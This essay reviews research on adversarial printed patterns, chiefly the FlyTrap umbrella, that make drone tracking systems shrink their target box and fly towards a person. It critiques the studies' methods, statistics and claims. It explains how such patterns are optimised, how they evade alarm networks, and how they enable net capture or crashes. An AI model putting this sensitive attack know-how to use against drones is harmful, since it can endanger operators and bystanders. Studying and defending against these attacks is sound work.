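For these tests, the researchers showed the patterns on a 50-inch television indoors and filmed people with a Parrot Bebop 2 drone. They adjusted the camera images for the room's lighting to see how well the patterns could work under good conditions. With the drone held in one place, the tracker jumped to the pattern and stayed there in 57 of 80 runs. The person could draw the tracker back by standing directly in front of the pattern, but it returned to the pattern as soon as the person moved on.

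In another 18 runs, the tracker steered the drone, and the pattern held the tracker's box in only six. The success rate fell from 71 per cent to 33 per cent once the drone moved. The drone's momentum often carried the camera along with the person, so the tracker found the person again. Wiyatno and Xu also blame motion blur and changing reflections on the screen, which their simulation had left out. Tests with a fixed camera are therefore an unreliable guide to how a drone will behave.

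Wiyatno and Xu describe a control method that uses the area of the tracker's bounding box to keep the drone's distance from its target. They judged each run by whether the tracker left the person, and did not report how close the drone came to the television.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Single Object Tracking*, designed a printed patch small enough for the target to wear and intended to work on any member of a category, such as any person. They report that it misled two related trackers, SiamRPN++ and SiamMask, in both standard test videos and physical scenes. They noticed that these trackers penalise sudden changes, which makes it hard to drag the tracking box away from the target. Some of their patches therefore changed the box's shape instead, and an attacker could choose whether it grew or shrank.

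The paper criticises the 2019 work for needing a 2.6 m by 2 m poster, since an attack with one half that size failed. Those figures come from the simulations, and the real tests used a much smaller television. The paper's stronger objection is that a poster beside the path appears only in the later frames, so the operator can select the person again from a picture without the poster. A patch on the person's clothes would also appear in the new template frame.

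Ding and colleagues designed their patch to keep working after the tracker restarts, so selecting the target again does not always end an attack that makes the tracker lose it. But nobody has shown this with a drone. Xie and colleagues object that a patch the size of a sheet of paper is barely visible from the air.

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, a system that uses projected images instead of printed ones. It finds suitable surfaces in a scene and projects images on to them to move a tracker's box off a target or on to one. In a self-driving car, a misplaced box could lead to a collision or an unnecessary stop, and in video surveillance it could hide someone entering a restricted area. Across digital and physical tests combined, AttrackZone succeeded 92 per cent of the time and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average.

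Unlike a poster, a projector can change its image as the scene changes, but it needs a flat surface close to the target and light dim enough for the image to show. Neither condition holds when a drone follows a person across a field in daylight, so the 92 per cent figure is weak evidence about outdoor use against drones.

### Making a drone follow someone else

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) attacked trackers with sound instead of a visible pattern. Sound can disturb the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera, and the resulting camera movement can make the tracker confuse its target with another object nearby. In simulations with five trackers, the attack succeeded in 93.6 per cent of trials, with the tracker switching targets in 75.0 per cent and losing its target in 18.6 per cent. In tests on a commercial drone, some of them in flight, the overall success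 rate was 95.5 per cent, although the attackers did not know how the drone's tracker worked.

These rates are far higher than the six in 18 that Wiyatno and Xu achieved with a moving drone, but the conditions were very different. The main version of the attack assumes more access to the drone and more equipment than a person who finds one overhead would have. It also assumes an open space without other people or vehicles near the two possible targets. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer and, at its request, did not name the drone.

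*Banshee* also weakens the claim that switching is only a temporary nuisance. If a drone switches from its owner to the attacker, it may leave with the attacker, which the paper describes as effective capture. The owner can still reselect himself or take manual control, but only while he can see what is happening and his remote control is in range.

### Was *FlyTrap* the first?

Xie and colleagues say they were the first to define distance-pulling attacks on camera-based tracking drones. Most components of these attacks already existed, as the table shows. It covers the main earlier studies of physical patterns and the two digital studies that trained noise to shrink the tracker's bounding box.

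| Study | Physical attack? | Aimed to shrink the box? | Did the tracker steer a real drone? | Measured how close the drone came? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiyatno and Xu | Yes | In some versions | Yes | No |
| Yan and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Yes | In some versions | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Muller and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
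| Xie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow claim is consistent with these earlier studies. They treated a smaller bounding box as a way to lose the target or as another tracking error, while *FlyTrap* aimed to change the drone's distance from its target and measured that distance. DoubleStar, an earlier attack on drones, falsified distance, but it targeted the stereo cameras used to prevent collisions rather than the tracker.

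Xie and colleagues overstate some of the limits of earlier work. They say that the systems in earlier physical studies, including Wiyatno and Xu's from 2019, did not involve distance control, but Wiyatno and Xu describe control by box area and let their tracker steer a drone. Wiyatno and Xu did compute their patterns without modelling the drone's response, but they ran a closed-loop test. Xie and colleagues also say that earlier experiments had not shown that a single pattern could work on new people and backgrounds. However, Ding and colleagues had designed their patches to do this, and Wiyatno and Xu had transferred patterns from simulated scenes to real people in a real room.

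The 2019 runs may have included an unintended distance-pulling attack. If the box settled on a striped area smaller than the person, the controller should have flown the drone towards the television. Wiyatno and Xu published a video of many of their runs, so someone could still check whether this happened.

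## How can a printed pattern make the tracking box keep shrinking?

A pattern that draws a drone closer has to shrink the tracker's bounding box without making the tracker lose its target. This is difficult because a small part of an umbrella looks little like a person, and if the confidence score drops too low, the controller ignores the box and the drone stops approaching. The box also has to keep shrinking as the drone approaches, because a box around a region of fixed size would stop the drone at a fixed distance.

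### Why an umbrella?

An umbrella provides a large, nearly flat surface for the pattern, and a person can carry it folded and open it when a drone appears. It needs no power supply and looks normal outdoors. The person can turn it towards the drone, so the camera gets an almost frontal view of the pattern. A pattern on a shirt would face sideways while the drone looked down at it.

In the 2019 tests with a television, the person stayed in view beside the screen, and the tracker often found them again. An open umbrella held towards the drone covers the person's upper body, so the tracker has less of them to detect. But Xie and colleagues observed that trackers mostly kept working when the umbrella had no adversarial pattern.

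The FlyTrap paper describes the umbrella as a practical way to deliver the pattern and does not claim the printed surface as its main scientific contribution. The newer idea is how FlyTrap's software computes the pattern, by adjusting a picture according to how a particular tracker responds to it. Bell (2026), in the university's own account, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, and the technology site Tom's Hardware both call the designs AI-generated, which wrongly suggests an image generator that turns a written request into a picture.

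### What the software looks for

The software searches for the pattern with the smallest objective, a number that measures how far a pattern is from doing what its designers want. FlyTrap's objective is a sum of several penalties.

One penalty grows with the difference between the tracker's output and a small box that the designers choose at the centre of the umbrella. It applies to all of the tracker's candidate boxes, although the controller uses only the one with the highest score. If every candidate is small and central, it matters little which one has the highest score. The central position also keeps the box away from the umbrella's edge, where it might include the person's legs.

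FlyTrap works only if the tracker stays confident in a wrong box, so it also penalizes low confidence scores, and the penalty rises steeply as the score approaches zero. This is the clearest difference from the 2020 cooling-shrinking attack, which lowered the scores on purpose.

In the passer-by test, Xie and colleagues added the pattern to the video digitally. The box stayed on the umbrella even after the passer-by entered the search region, which they attribute to the pattern's higher score. This was a single case study, so it doesn't show how the pattern would perform in a crowd.

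The objective also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring dots. Without this penalty, the search can produce fine speckle that affects a network given the exact pixels, but a printer may not reproduce it and a distant camera would blur it. The penalty favours larger areas of similar colour, which are more likely to survive printing.

The designers can add further penalties so that the pattern also misleads other networks, such as one that estimates body posture. This is meant to keep software that checks the tracker from raising an alarm.

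No pattern fully satisfies all the requirements. SiamRPN's size penalty, for example, makes high confidence harder to get with a tiny box. The best pattern is a compromise that differs from one tracker to another.

### One picture for many views

A pattern that works on one image may fail after a slight change in the camera's position. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites earlier findings that ordinary adversarial images stopped working when the angle or viewpoint changed. It introduced a method called expectation over transformation, in which the software searches for the picture with the best average result over many simulated views. In symbols, the software looks for the pattern A that minimises

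E[L(t(A))],

where t is a randomly chosen change, such as a tilt or dimmer light, L is the objective, and E means the average over all the changes that the designers want to allow for. The software can't test every possible change, so it estimates the average from random samples.

Suppose one pattern has a penalty of 1 when the umbrella faces the camera and 9 when the umbrella is tilted, while another has a penalty of 3 in both positions. If both positions are equally likely, the average penalties are 5 and 3, so the software selects the second pattern even though the first is better from the front. However, a pattern with a low average penalty may still fail at one angle or in one kind of light.

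The 2017 method also limited how different the altered picture could look from the original, because it was meant to change an object's classification without obviously changing its appearance. FlyTrap has no original picture to preserve, and people expect umbrellas to have designs on them, so the software can use the whole surface freely.

The software accounts for the umbrella's shape by wrapping the flat design around a 3D computer model and calculating how it would look to the camera. It then varies the tilt, rotation, brightness, contrast, colour and image noise. In a digital test of imperfect aim, the scores changed little when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the camera, but fell substantially at 30 degrees.

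Like Wiyatno and Xu's earlier simulation, the list of simulated changes leaves out motion blur. A drone that accelerates towards the umbrella may record a blurred pattern.

Bell writes that FlyTrap can work in a variety of weather and lighting conditions. Xie and colleagues simulated changes in light and colour to achieve this, but they don't break their results down by weather. Performance in rain, in wind or with the sun behind the umbrella remains largely unmeasured.

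### Simulating the approach

Most of the changes above concern a drone at one distance. As a drone approaches, the umbrella looks larger and more detailed to the camera, so a pattern computed only for 12 m may behave differently at 3 m. Progressive distance-pulling therefore computes the pattern for the whole approach.

The software starts with a real video frame and estimates how far away the umbrella was. It then enlarges the frame in stages to simulate shorter distances. At each stage, it redraws the patterned umbrella from the three-dimensional model with the detail a nearer camera would record. The objective covers all the stages together, and each stage can have its own target size for the box.

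At each stage, the box must be small enough to make the drone fly on to the next distance. Xie and colleagues calculate this upper limit from the stopping-point theorem, with the confusion of lengths and areas described earlier. They could aim for the smallest possible box at every stage, but they generally advise against this because a box that shrinks suddenly is easier for an alarm system to detect.

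The umbrellas printed to study the approach were designed to produce the smallest box anyway, so the advantage of the progressive ones can't have come from carefully graded targets. It must have come mainly from computing the pattern over views at many distances.

Xie and colleagues call this a closed-loop simulation, but the simulated drone moves forward in fixed steps regardless of the tracker's output. In a real closed loop, the tracking box determines whether the drone moves. The shortcut is reasonable if the pattern meets its target at every stage, because each box would then bring the drone to the next distance. But if the pattern misses its target at 5 m, the simulation still continues to 4 m, while a real drone would stop.

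Enlarging a picture also differs from moving closer. Suppose a person stands 12 m from the drone, with a wall 12 m behind them. When the drone flies to 6 m from the person, the person appears twice as large, but the wall is still 18 m away and appears only a third larger. Enlarging the original picture doubles both. The false background probably matters most at the start. If the search region has 16 times the area of the box, it is four times as wide and as tall. Once a central box is less than a quarter as wide and as tall as the umbrella, the search region lies almost entirely on the umbrella, and the tracker receives hardly any of the background or the person.

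### A standing figure and a cascade

The two methods produced very different patterns when the researchers computed them against the tracker MixFormer. Without progressive distance-pulling, the pattern contained a shape like a standing person, even though the objective rewarded only a small box with a high score. The shape probably appeared because every template in the training videos showed a person, so something person-like reliably produced a good match.

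With progressive distance-pulling, the pattern became what the researchers call a structured cascade of smaller shapes within larger ones. With the earlier example camera, a detail 10 cm wide covers about 8 pixels at 12 m and 50 pixels at 2 m. At long range, the tracker can respond only to the larger shapes. As the drone approaches, the smaller ones become clear enough to attract the box, which shrinks again.

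The tracker's cropping may help keep the box shrinking. The search region shrinks with the box, so details near the middle of the umbrella take up more of the network's input. This explanation fits the trackers' design, but Xie and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by keeping the search region the same size.

An earlier paper, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), used a similar nested pattern to mislead object detectors from both near and far. It computed one pattern for long range and another for short range, placed one inside the other, and reports success at distances from 1 to 25 m. That pattern only had to keep causing a detection error at each distance, whereas FlyTrap's has to make the box cover a smaller part of the umbrella as the drone approaches. FlyTrap's nested structure also came out of the calculation and wasn't assembled from separate pieces.

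The cascade keeps shrinking the box, but the standing figure is still useful despite its fixed size because it transfers better to trackers other than the one it was computed against.

### Scoring patterns on recorded video

Before printing anything, Xie and colleagues compared the patterns on their own drone videos. They filmed four people in grass fields and car parks, on a road and on bare ground. The 23 training videos contained 11,898 frames and the 25 evaluation videos 13,594. In the first part of each video, the person was in plain view and supplied the template. The person then opened an umbrella and pointed it at the drone, and software added the pattern to the umbrella.

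A frame counted as a success if it met three conditions:

- The area of the tracker's box was no more than a chosen fraction of the umbrella's visible area.
- The confidence score was at least a chosen value.
- The whole box lay inside the outline of the umbrella.

The last condition prevents the pattern from getting credit for a small box that the tracker has placed on something else.

The success rate depends on the size and confidence limits chosen, so the researchers set each limit at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 and averaged the results. They call this average the mean attack success rate (mASR). Suppose a box inside the umbrella covers 30 per cent of its area and has a confidence score of 0.75. It meets seven of the nine size limits and seven of the nine confidence limits. If each size limit is combined with each confidence limit, the attack succeeds on that frame in 49 of 81 combinations,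 or about 60 per cent.

An mASR of 60 per cent could therefore mean that every frame had a moderately small box, as in the example, or that 60 per cent of the frames had a tiny box with high confidence and the rest failed completely. A drone might approach steadily in the first case and intermittently in the second. The score doesn't mean that the attack would pull in a drone six times out of ten.

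The score also has a ceiling. Confident boxes that cover a tenth or a hundredth of the umbrella both meet every limit, although the smaller box would bring the drone much closer. The score therefore can't distinguish a pattern that brings a drone within range of a net from one that causes a collision.

Comparing mASR between trackers also needs care, because two networks may give different confidence scores to equally good matches if they weren't trained to score on a common scale. A low mASR might reflect a tracker that gives low scores in general. Xie and colleagues use mASR mainly to compare many patterns before printing a few.

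### Familiar people and places

For the main comparison, the researchers computed the patterns from videos of two people in two places and tested them on six other videos of the same people and places. They also tested the target-photo baseline, an umbrella carrying a small photograph of the tracked person, which someone can make without knowing anything about neural networks.

| Tracker | Photograph | FlyTrap without the progressive design | FlyTrap with it |
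|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

Progressive distance-pulling raised the score on all four trackers, by 6.5 points on the ResNet version of SiamRPN and by 36.7 points on MixFormer. Xie and colleagues regard FlyTrap without progressive distance-pulling as roughly equivalent to earlier box-shrinking attacks with an umbrella and FlyTrap's other improvements added. On that view, the simulated approach accounts for the rise from 33.9 to 53.6 per cent.

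The photograph did better than the non-progressive pattern on three of the four trackers. The progressive pattern beat the photograph on average, but narrowly lost to it on the AlexNet version of SiamRPN, so Xie and colleagues overstate the result when they write that FlyTrap "consistently outperforms" the photograph.

A gap of a few points in this table is little evidence that one method is better than another. The researchers give one score for each pattern and tracker, without showing how much it would vary if they repeated the calculation. When they added a requirement meant to avoid one kind of alarm, the progressive pattern's score on the AlexNet tracker rose from 35.6 to 51.1 per cent. An extra requirement shouldn't make the best possible pattern any better at shrinking the box on the videos used to compute it, so either the original search had missed a better pattern or the requirement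 happened to help on new videos.

### How fair was the photograph test?

If the printed figure is large, the box shrinks very little, and if it is tiny, the tracker may not recognise it. Small figures misled MixFormer more easily, while medium-sized ones worked better against the SiamRPN trackers. The researchers attribute this difference to SiamRPN's penalty on large changes in size.

Xie and colleagues tried the photograph at many sizes and used the one with the highest average score. Choosing the size on evaluation videos gave the photograph an advantage. But they used the same size for all four trackers, which put it at a disadvantage because the best size differed between trackers. FlyTrap had a separate pattern for each tracker.

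According to the published description, each photograph showed the same person and place as the video, but there were 96 tests, from 16 photographs and six videos. These details seem inconsistent, because each photograph showed a different combination of person and place, so a video could match only one of them. The count may be wrong. If it is right, most of the tests used a photograph of the wrong person or place, and a matching photograph might have scored higher than 36.0 per cent. The group has published its code and data, so other researchers could check.

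### New people and places

Someone who prepares an umbrella can't know where a drone will follow them. The researchers therefore tested the same progressive patterns on 19 more videos that showed a new place, a new person or both. The table gives the scores for each tracker, with the photograph's average in the last row.

| Tracker | Familiar | New place | New person | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
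| MixFormer | 78.7% | 85.9% | 40.4% | 34.1% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 35.6% | 50.2% | 67.9% | 33.0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 50.8% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 42.8% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 49.1% | 55.9% | 54.5% | 26.0% |
| FlyTrap average | 53.6% | 61.8% | 56.6% | 34.0% |
| Photograph average | 36.0% | 27.3% | 15.0% | 12.6% |

The patterns scored higher on average in new places than in familiar ones. A change of place is unlikely to help an attack, so the new videos were probably easier. Each column is based on six or seven videos, and the study had only two new people and two new places. The results show the patterns can work outside the scenes used to make them, but give only a rough idea of how well.

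With a new person, MixFormer's score fell by about half, while all three SiamRPN scores rose. MixFormer mixes the template into its analysis from the start, so its match may depend more on who is in the template. The difference could also be chance, since the test included only two new people.

When both the person and the place were new, the average fell to 34.0 per cent. This is more than a third below the score for familiar scenes, though Xie and colleagues call it slightly lower. It is still 21.4 points above the photograph's score. They say on their conference poster that different people can use FlyTrap in different locations. The digital results support this, although the attack weakens considerably when both change.

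The relevant column depends on who makes the umbrella. People who make their own can use videos or a photograph of themselves, so only the place is new, and the scores are 61.8 per cent for FlyTrap and 27.3 per cent for the photograph. If someone sells the same umbrella to strangers, both the buyer and the place are new, and the scores are 34.0 per cent for FlyTrap and 12.6 per cent for the photograph.

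The photograph's weaker results in new places may be due to the original background it included. A tracker's template usually contains a little of the scene around the target, so a photograph taken on grass may match a template taken on grass better than it matches a template taken in a car park. Clothes would probably matter too, because a tracker looks for the person as they appeared when the operator selected them.

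### What the photograph reveals about trackers

The photograph's success in familiar scenes suggests that part of the weakness depends little on specially computed patterns. A small picture of the target resembles the template, so the tracker can mistake it for the person.

This limits some defences. Keeping the tracker secret makes a pattern harder to compute, but anyone can print a photograph. Training the network to resist computed patterns might leave the photograph just as effective. Training it to reject pictures of people could help, but the tracker might then also lose real people who are small in the image or partly hidden.

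In familiar scenes, the non-progressive pattern scored no better on average than the photograph, even though it was computed with full knowledge of the tracker. The published tests in new scenes used only progressive patterns, so they don't show whether non-progressive ones keep their strength there better than a photograph does. The umbrella that later worked on commercial drones carried the standing figure, which came from the non-progressive method. Flights with the photograph umbrella could show whether the figure worked because of the computation or simply because it looked like a small person, but Xie and colleagues report none.

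## What happened when the patterns were tested on real drones?

With the two progressive patterns, the researchers' own drone ended every run within half a metre of the umbrella, but a person was carrying the drone along the ground. A different umbrella pulled in three commercial drones on some flights and failed on others. Xie and colleagues also filmed printed umbrellas with a phone to measure how far away they still worked. The three experiments used different cameras and measures of success, so a success rate from one doesn't apply to the others.

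### Umbrellas filmed with a phone

The open-loop phone test used four printed umbrellas. Two carried patterns computed against MixFormer, one with the progressive design and one without it. The other two carried the corresponding patterns for the ResNet version of SiamRPN. At each distance, the researchers recorded ten seconds of video with an iPhone 16, ran the tracker on the recording and calculated the average shrink rate.

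At every distance between 2 and 8 m, the progressive patterns produced smaller boxes than the non-progressive ones, and their boxes covered less of the umbrella as the phone came closer. The non-progressive patterns still shrank the box considerably. The scale on the chart in Xie and colleagues' conference talk ends at about 0.3, so within 8 m even these patterns kept the box to roughly a third of the umbrella or less. On an umbrella 1 m across, a square box with 30 per cent of the area is about 55 cm tall. With a box of that size, a controller that holds the box height constant would bring a drone from 12 m to about 3.9 m.

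The roughly 600 frames in each recording show nearly the same view, so their average is closer to one measurement than to 600. It would probably change somewhat if the light were different or someone else held the umbrella.

Xie and colleagues computed the patterns from footage shot at up to 20 m, and the effect held to that distance. With some umbrellas it continued to 30 or 40 m, but the standard for this longer range was low. In their slides, they count the attack as working beyond 30 m if the shrink rate is below 1, meaning only that the box is smaller than the umbrella.

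A box slightly smaller than the umbrella may not pull a drone in at all. In the earlier example, the umbrella fills a box 1 m square, and the person's box is 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, an area of 0.85 square metres. A drone that holds the box's area constant would therefore back away from a box as large as the umbrella, and would come closer only if the shrink rate were below 0.85. At a rate of 0.7, a drone 30 m away would move in to about 27 m, and it would come closer still only if the box shrank again. A drone that holds the box's height constant would be easier to pull in, because the umbrella is shorter than the person.

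The phone's camera also recorded pictures 3,840 pixels wide, while the camera on the group's own drone recorded them 640 pixels wide. If both cameras had the same field of view, an umbrella 30 m from the phone would cover as many pixels as one 5 m from the drone. Xie and colleagues name the camera's resolution and optics as a primary limit on the attack's range. They point out that popular consumer drones record 4K video, as the phone did. However, a drone that records in 4K may give its tracker a smaller copy of the picture to save computing time.

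### A drone carried along the ground

For the white-box test, the group built a medium-sized quadcopter with a small onboard NVIDIA computer to run the tracker. A person carried the drone instead of flying it, both for safety and because distances are easier to measure on the ground. The person moved it forward until the box on the umbrella was as large as the original box around the target. The test was still closed-loop because the tracker's output determined where the drone went, and the person replaced only the motors and the flight controller.

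The researchers tested each of six umbrellas from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m. Four umbrellas had non-progressive patterns, one for each tracker. The other two had progressive patterns, one for MixFormer and one for SiamRPN with ResNet.

The researchers compared each final distance with three thresholds. A net gun can reach a drone at about 9 m. At 6 m the drone is within range of DoubleStar, an earlier attack that projects light into stereo cameras. At 0.5 m someone can hit the drone by pushing the umbrella forward. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs. Its last row, added here for comparison, shows how a drone that never moved would have scored, assuming the seven starting points were 1 m apart.

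| Pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, progressive | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, progressive | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| MixFormer, non-progressive | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet, non-progressive | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, non-progressive | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet, non-progressive | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
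| No movement at all | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The perfect scores at 9 m mean little because four of the seven starting positions already met that threshold before anyone opened an umbrella. From the other three, the drone had to move at most a quarter of the way closer. The 6 m threshold is more demanding, since a drone that starts at 12 m has to halve its distance.

Only the 0.5 m column separates the two methods. There, for both MixFormer and the ResNet tracker, the progressive pattern succeeded in all seven runs and the non-progressive one in none. If the method made no difference, a split like this in this direction would occur by chance about once in 3,400 sets of fourteen runs. But each method was tested with only one umbrella per tracker, so the comparison can't show how often a newly computed progressive pattern would do as well.

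Xie and colleagues report that the shrink rate fell with distance even more clearly in the low-resolution pictures from the group's camera than in those from the phone. This is probably because a low-resolution camera blurs the smaller shapes of the cascade until the drone is close, so each of them attracts the box later.

The table does not show where the drone stopped with the non-progressive patterns. If the box stays on one part of the umbrella, the drone should stop at a fixed fraction of its starting distance. The MobileNet umbrella missed the 6 m threshold once, presumably in the run from 12 m, the longest start. If so, the run from 11 m succeeded, and the fraction would be between 50 and 55 per cent. With the other three patterns, a drone that started at 12 m could have stopped at any distance between about 1 and 6 m, based on the published figures.

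Xie and colleagues write that carrying the drone "closely approximates the outcome of an autonomous closed-loop flight". This is reasonable for where the drone stops, which depends mainly on the size of the box, but less convincing for how it gets there. A person walks slowly and stops on time, whereas a flying drone tilts, blurs its pictures as it accelerates and can overshoot. In the 2019 tests by Wiyatno and Xu, the attack became much less reliable once the tracker steered the drone. A carried drone also views the umbrella from roughly the height at which someone holds it, not from several metres above.

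The conditions were also favourable because the person and the place were the same as in the videos used to compute the patterns. The digital scores had been much lower when both were new. The last column, labelled "crash" in the original paper, shows how often the drone came close enough to hit, though nothing crashed in this test.

### Thirty flights with commercial drones

The researchers flew three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, ten times each against the umbrella with the human-shaped pattern. They had computed this pattern against MixFormer without the progressive design. In each flight they took off, switched on tracking and then used the umbrella. The Mini 4 Pro started 12 m from the person, and the other two started at their factory setting of about 2 m.

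An observer walked beside the flight path and used markers on the ground to estimate how far the drone had moved. The researchers read its height from the flight log or the controller and combined the two with Pythagoras's theorem. A drone 5.3 m up and 4 m away along the ground is 6.6 m away. If height was measured from the ground, this formula can't have identified the crashes, because a drone touching an umbrella 1.5 m up would still measure at least 1.5 m away. The researchers must have either identified crashes by contact or measured height from near the umbrella.

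| Drone and starting distance | Came within | Flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, 12 m | 9 m | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, 12 m | 6 m | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, 12 m | 0.5 m | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| DJI Neo, about 2 m | 0.5 m | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| HoverAir X1, about 2 m | 0.5 m | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |

The paper gives only the success rates. The intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method for small samples, give the range of underlying rates that fit each count reasonably well. Six successes in ten flights could come from an attack that works a third of the time or four times in five. The HoverAir may be no easier to crash than the Neo, because a difference of two flights in ten could easily be luck. The Mini 4 Pro never crashed in the tests, but that result is still compatible with a crash rate of one flight in four.

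These intervals also treat the flights as independent. Ten flights with one umbrella, perhaps on the same field and in the same light, share conditions that may have helped or hindered the attack. The uncertainty about how well the attack would work for another person with another umbrella is therefore larger than the intervals show.

The Mini 4 Pro came within 9 m in 60 per cent of flights. That figure does not measure captures, although the researchers did catch one with a net gun in a demonstration. They did not carry out a sensor attack on the Mini 4 Pro, so the 30 per cent is only the share of flights in which it came within 6 m. The crash figures need similar care, because the person in the filmed HoverAir demonstration struck the drone with the umbrella. The paper also reports collisions at relatively high speed.

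The public accounts don't separate the results by drone. The Military.com article *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* and Bell both list all three drones and then report that the attack could bring drones within reach of a net gun or make them crash. The researchers used only the Mini 4 Pro to test whether the attack could bring a drone within the net gun's range, because the two smaller drones start well inside it, and only the smaller drones crashed.

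Of the Mini 4 Pro's ten flights, four ended more than 9 m from the person, three between 6 and 9 m, and three closer than 6 m. With the same pattern and the MixFormer tracker, the carried drone had come within 6 m every time, including from 12 m. The attack was therefore much less reliable on the Mini 4 Pro. The unknown tracker, the real flight, or other parts of DJI's software may explain the drop, but their effects can't be separated because the experiment changed all three at once.

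There were no crashes, as expected with a figure of fixed size, and this pattern had never brought the carried drone to 0.5 m either. The Mini 4 Pro may also have stopped because of its obstacle sensors or because its software checks the tracking more carefully.

The smaller drones had a much shorter gap to close. Holding an umbrella at arm's length also puts it well over half a metre closer to the drone than the holder's body. Finally, Xie and colleagues observed that the two drones chased the shrunken target fast, and a fast drone can overshoot a stopping point only a metre ahead.

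These results apply to the drones as they were in 2025, because Xie and colleagues finished all their flights before 22 December of that year. They told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing, and later software may behave differently. They provide videos of the physical tests, but repeating the tests requires the drones and the printed umbrellas.

### One attack on the controller's screen

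During one flight of the Mini 4 Pro, the researchers recorded the remote control's screen, which shows DJI's own tracking box. The box first surrounds the person and later settles on a small part of the umbrella's pattern. The drone then speeds up towards the person and descends.

Xie and colleagues give the readings on their conference poster. At first the drone was 7.3 m up and hardly moving. A little later it was at 6.8 m, flying horizontally at 2.3 m/s and descending at 1 m/s. At the last reading it was at 5.3 m, flying horizontally at 5 m/s and descending at 2.5 m/s. The horizontal distance on the screen rose from 13 to 19 m, so it was presumably measured from the take-off point, not from the person.

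If the drone started at the standard 12 m and flew straight towards the person, it had covered 6 m forwards and 2 m downwards by the last reading and was roughly 6.4 m away. At its speed of 5.6 metres a second, it would have reached them in little more than a second. Since no Mini 4 Pro came within half a metre of the person, it must have braked hard soon after that reading.

The recording is also good evidence, though from only one flight, that the Mini 4 Pro uses box size to keep its distance. The box shrank and the drone flew forward, as that method predicts. DJI does not disclose whether its drones work this way. For the Neo and the HoverAir, the same mechanism is inferred from the way they approached.

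### Why did only one umbrella work?

The patterns computed against the three versions of SiamRPN failed on all three commercial drones. Xie and colleagues do not report how many flights they made with these patterns. They say they ran the commercial test to find out whether real products could be pulled in at all, not to test the progressive design, which they regard as a method for trackers the attacker knows.

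The two strongest results therefore came from different umbrellas. The progressive patterns brought a drone to half a metre when the researchers had a full copy of its tracker, but nobody has shown one working on a product. The human-shaped pattern worked on products, but it never brought any drone to half a metre from 6 m or more.

A digital experiment on transferability suggests why. The researchers ran each pattern against the trackers it had not been computed for, using the same recorded videos and the same score, mASR, as before. Non-progressive patterns scored 13.1 per cent on average and progressive ones 4.0 per cent. The human-shaped MixFormer pattern did best, averaging 18.2 per cent on the SiamRPN trackers.

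On an unfamiliar tracker, the non-progressive patterns kept almost two-fifths of the score they had reached against the trackers they were made for, while the progressive ones kept about a thirteenth. The progressive method seems to find details that trigger a strong response in one network and hardly any in others. By contrast, every tracker trained to follow people should respond to a figure that looks like a standing person.

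Xie and colleagues offer another explanation. MixFormer is a transformer, while the SiamRPN trackers are convolutional networks, and earlier work by others found that patterns computed against transformers tend to transfer better. The two explanations are hard to separate because the successful umbrella differed from the failed ones both in coming from a transformer and in showing a human figure. Flights with the progressive MixFormer pattern would help separate them, since it comes from the same network but has no standing figure.

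The umbrella pattern with the best digital transfer score was the one that worked in the air. However, there were only four umbrellas, one MixFormer and three SiamRPN, so a random guess would have had a one in four chance of picking it. Xie and colleagues conclude that a score of 18.2 per cent is enough for an attack on commercial drones, but this rests on one pattern. That result does not establish a score above which other patterns should be expected to work, because it is unknown how closely the DJI and HoverAir trackers resemble the public ones.

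### An adversarial pattern or a picture of a smaller person?

The researchers repeated the flights with a plain black umbrella to check whether a drone might come closer even without the printed image. Any open umbrella hides part of the person, and the tracker might draw a smaller box around what remains. None of the three drones reacted in ten tests. This control appears in the extended version of the paper but not in the symposium's proceedings.

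The description doesn't make clear whether the black umbrella was tested ten times with each drone or ten times altogether, but even ten altogether would be informative. The patterned umbrella succeeded in 20 of 30 flights, if coming within 9 m counts as success for the Mini 4 Pro, and the black one in none of ten. If the print made no difference, such a split would occur by chance about once in 4,600 times. The 6 m result alone is weaker evidence, because three successes in ten flights against none in ten would occur by chance about once in ten times.

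Posture could still have affected the comparison. Xie and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the person crouched so that the umbrella covered the whole body. But crouching shrinks the box and should bring a drone closer even without a pattern. The black umbrella controls for this only if the person crouched behind it in the same way, which the description doesn't specify. The screen recording is better evidence because it shows the box on a small part of the pattern, not around a crouching person.

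The researchers also considered brightness and colour by comparing the range of pixel values in their patterns. The pattern for SiamRPN with MobileNet had a very similar range to the human-shaped pattern but failed on every commercial drone, so the successful human-shaped umbrella probably did not work merely because of how light or dark it was.

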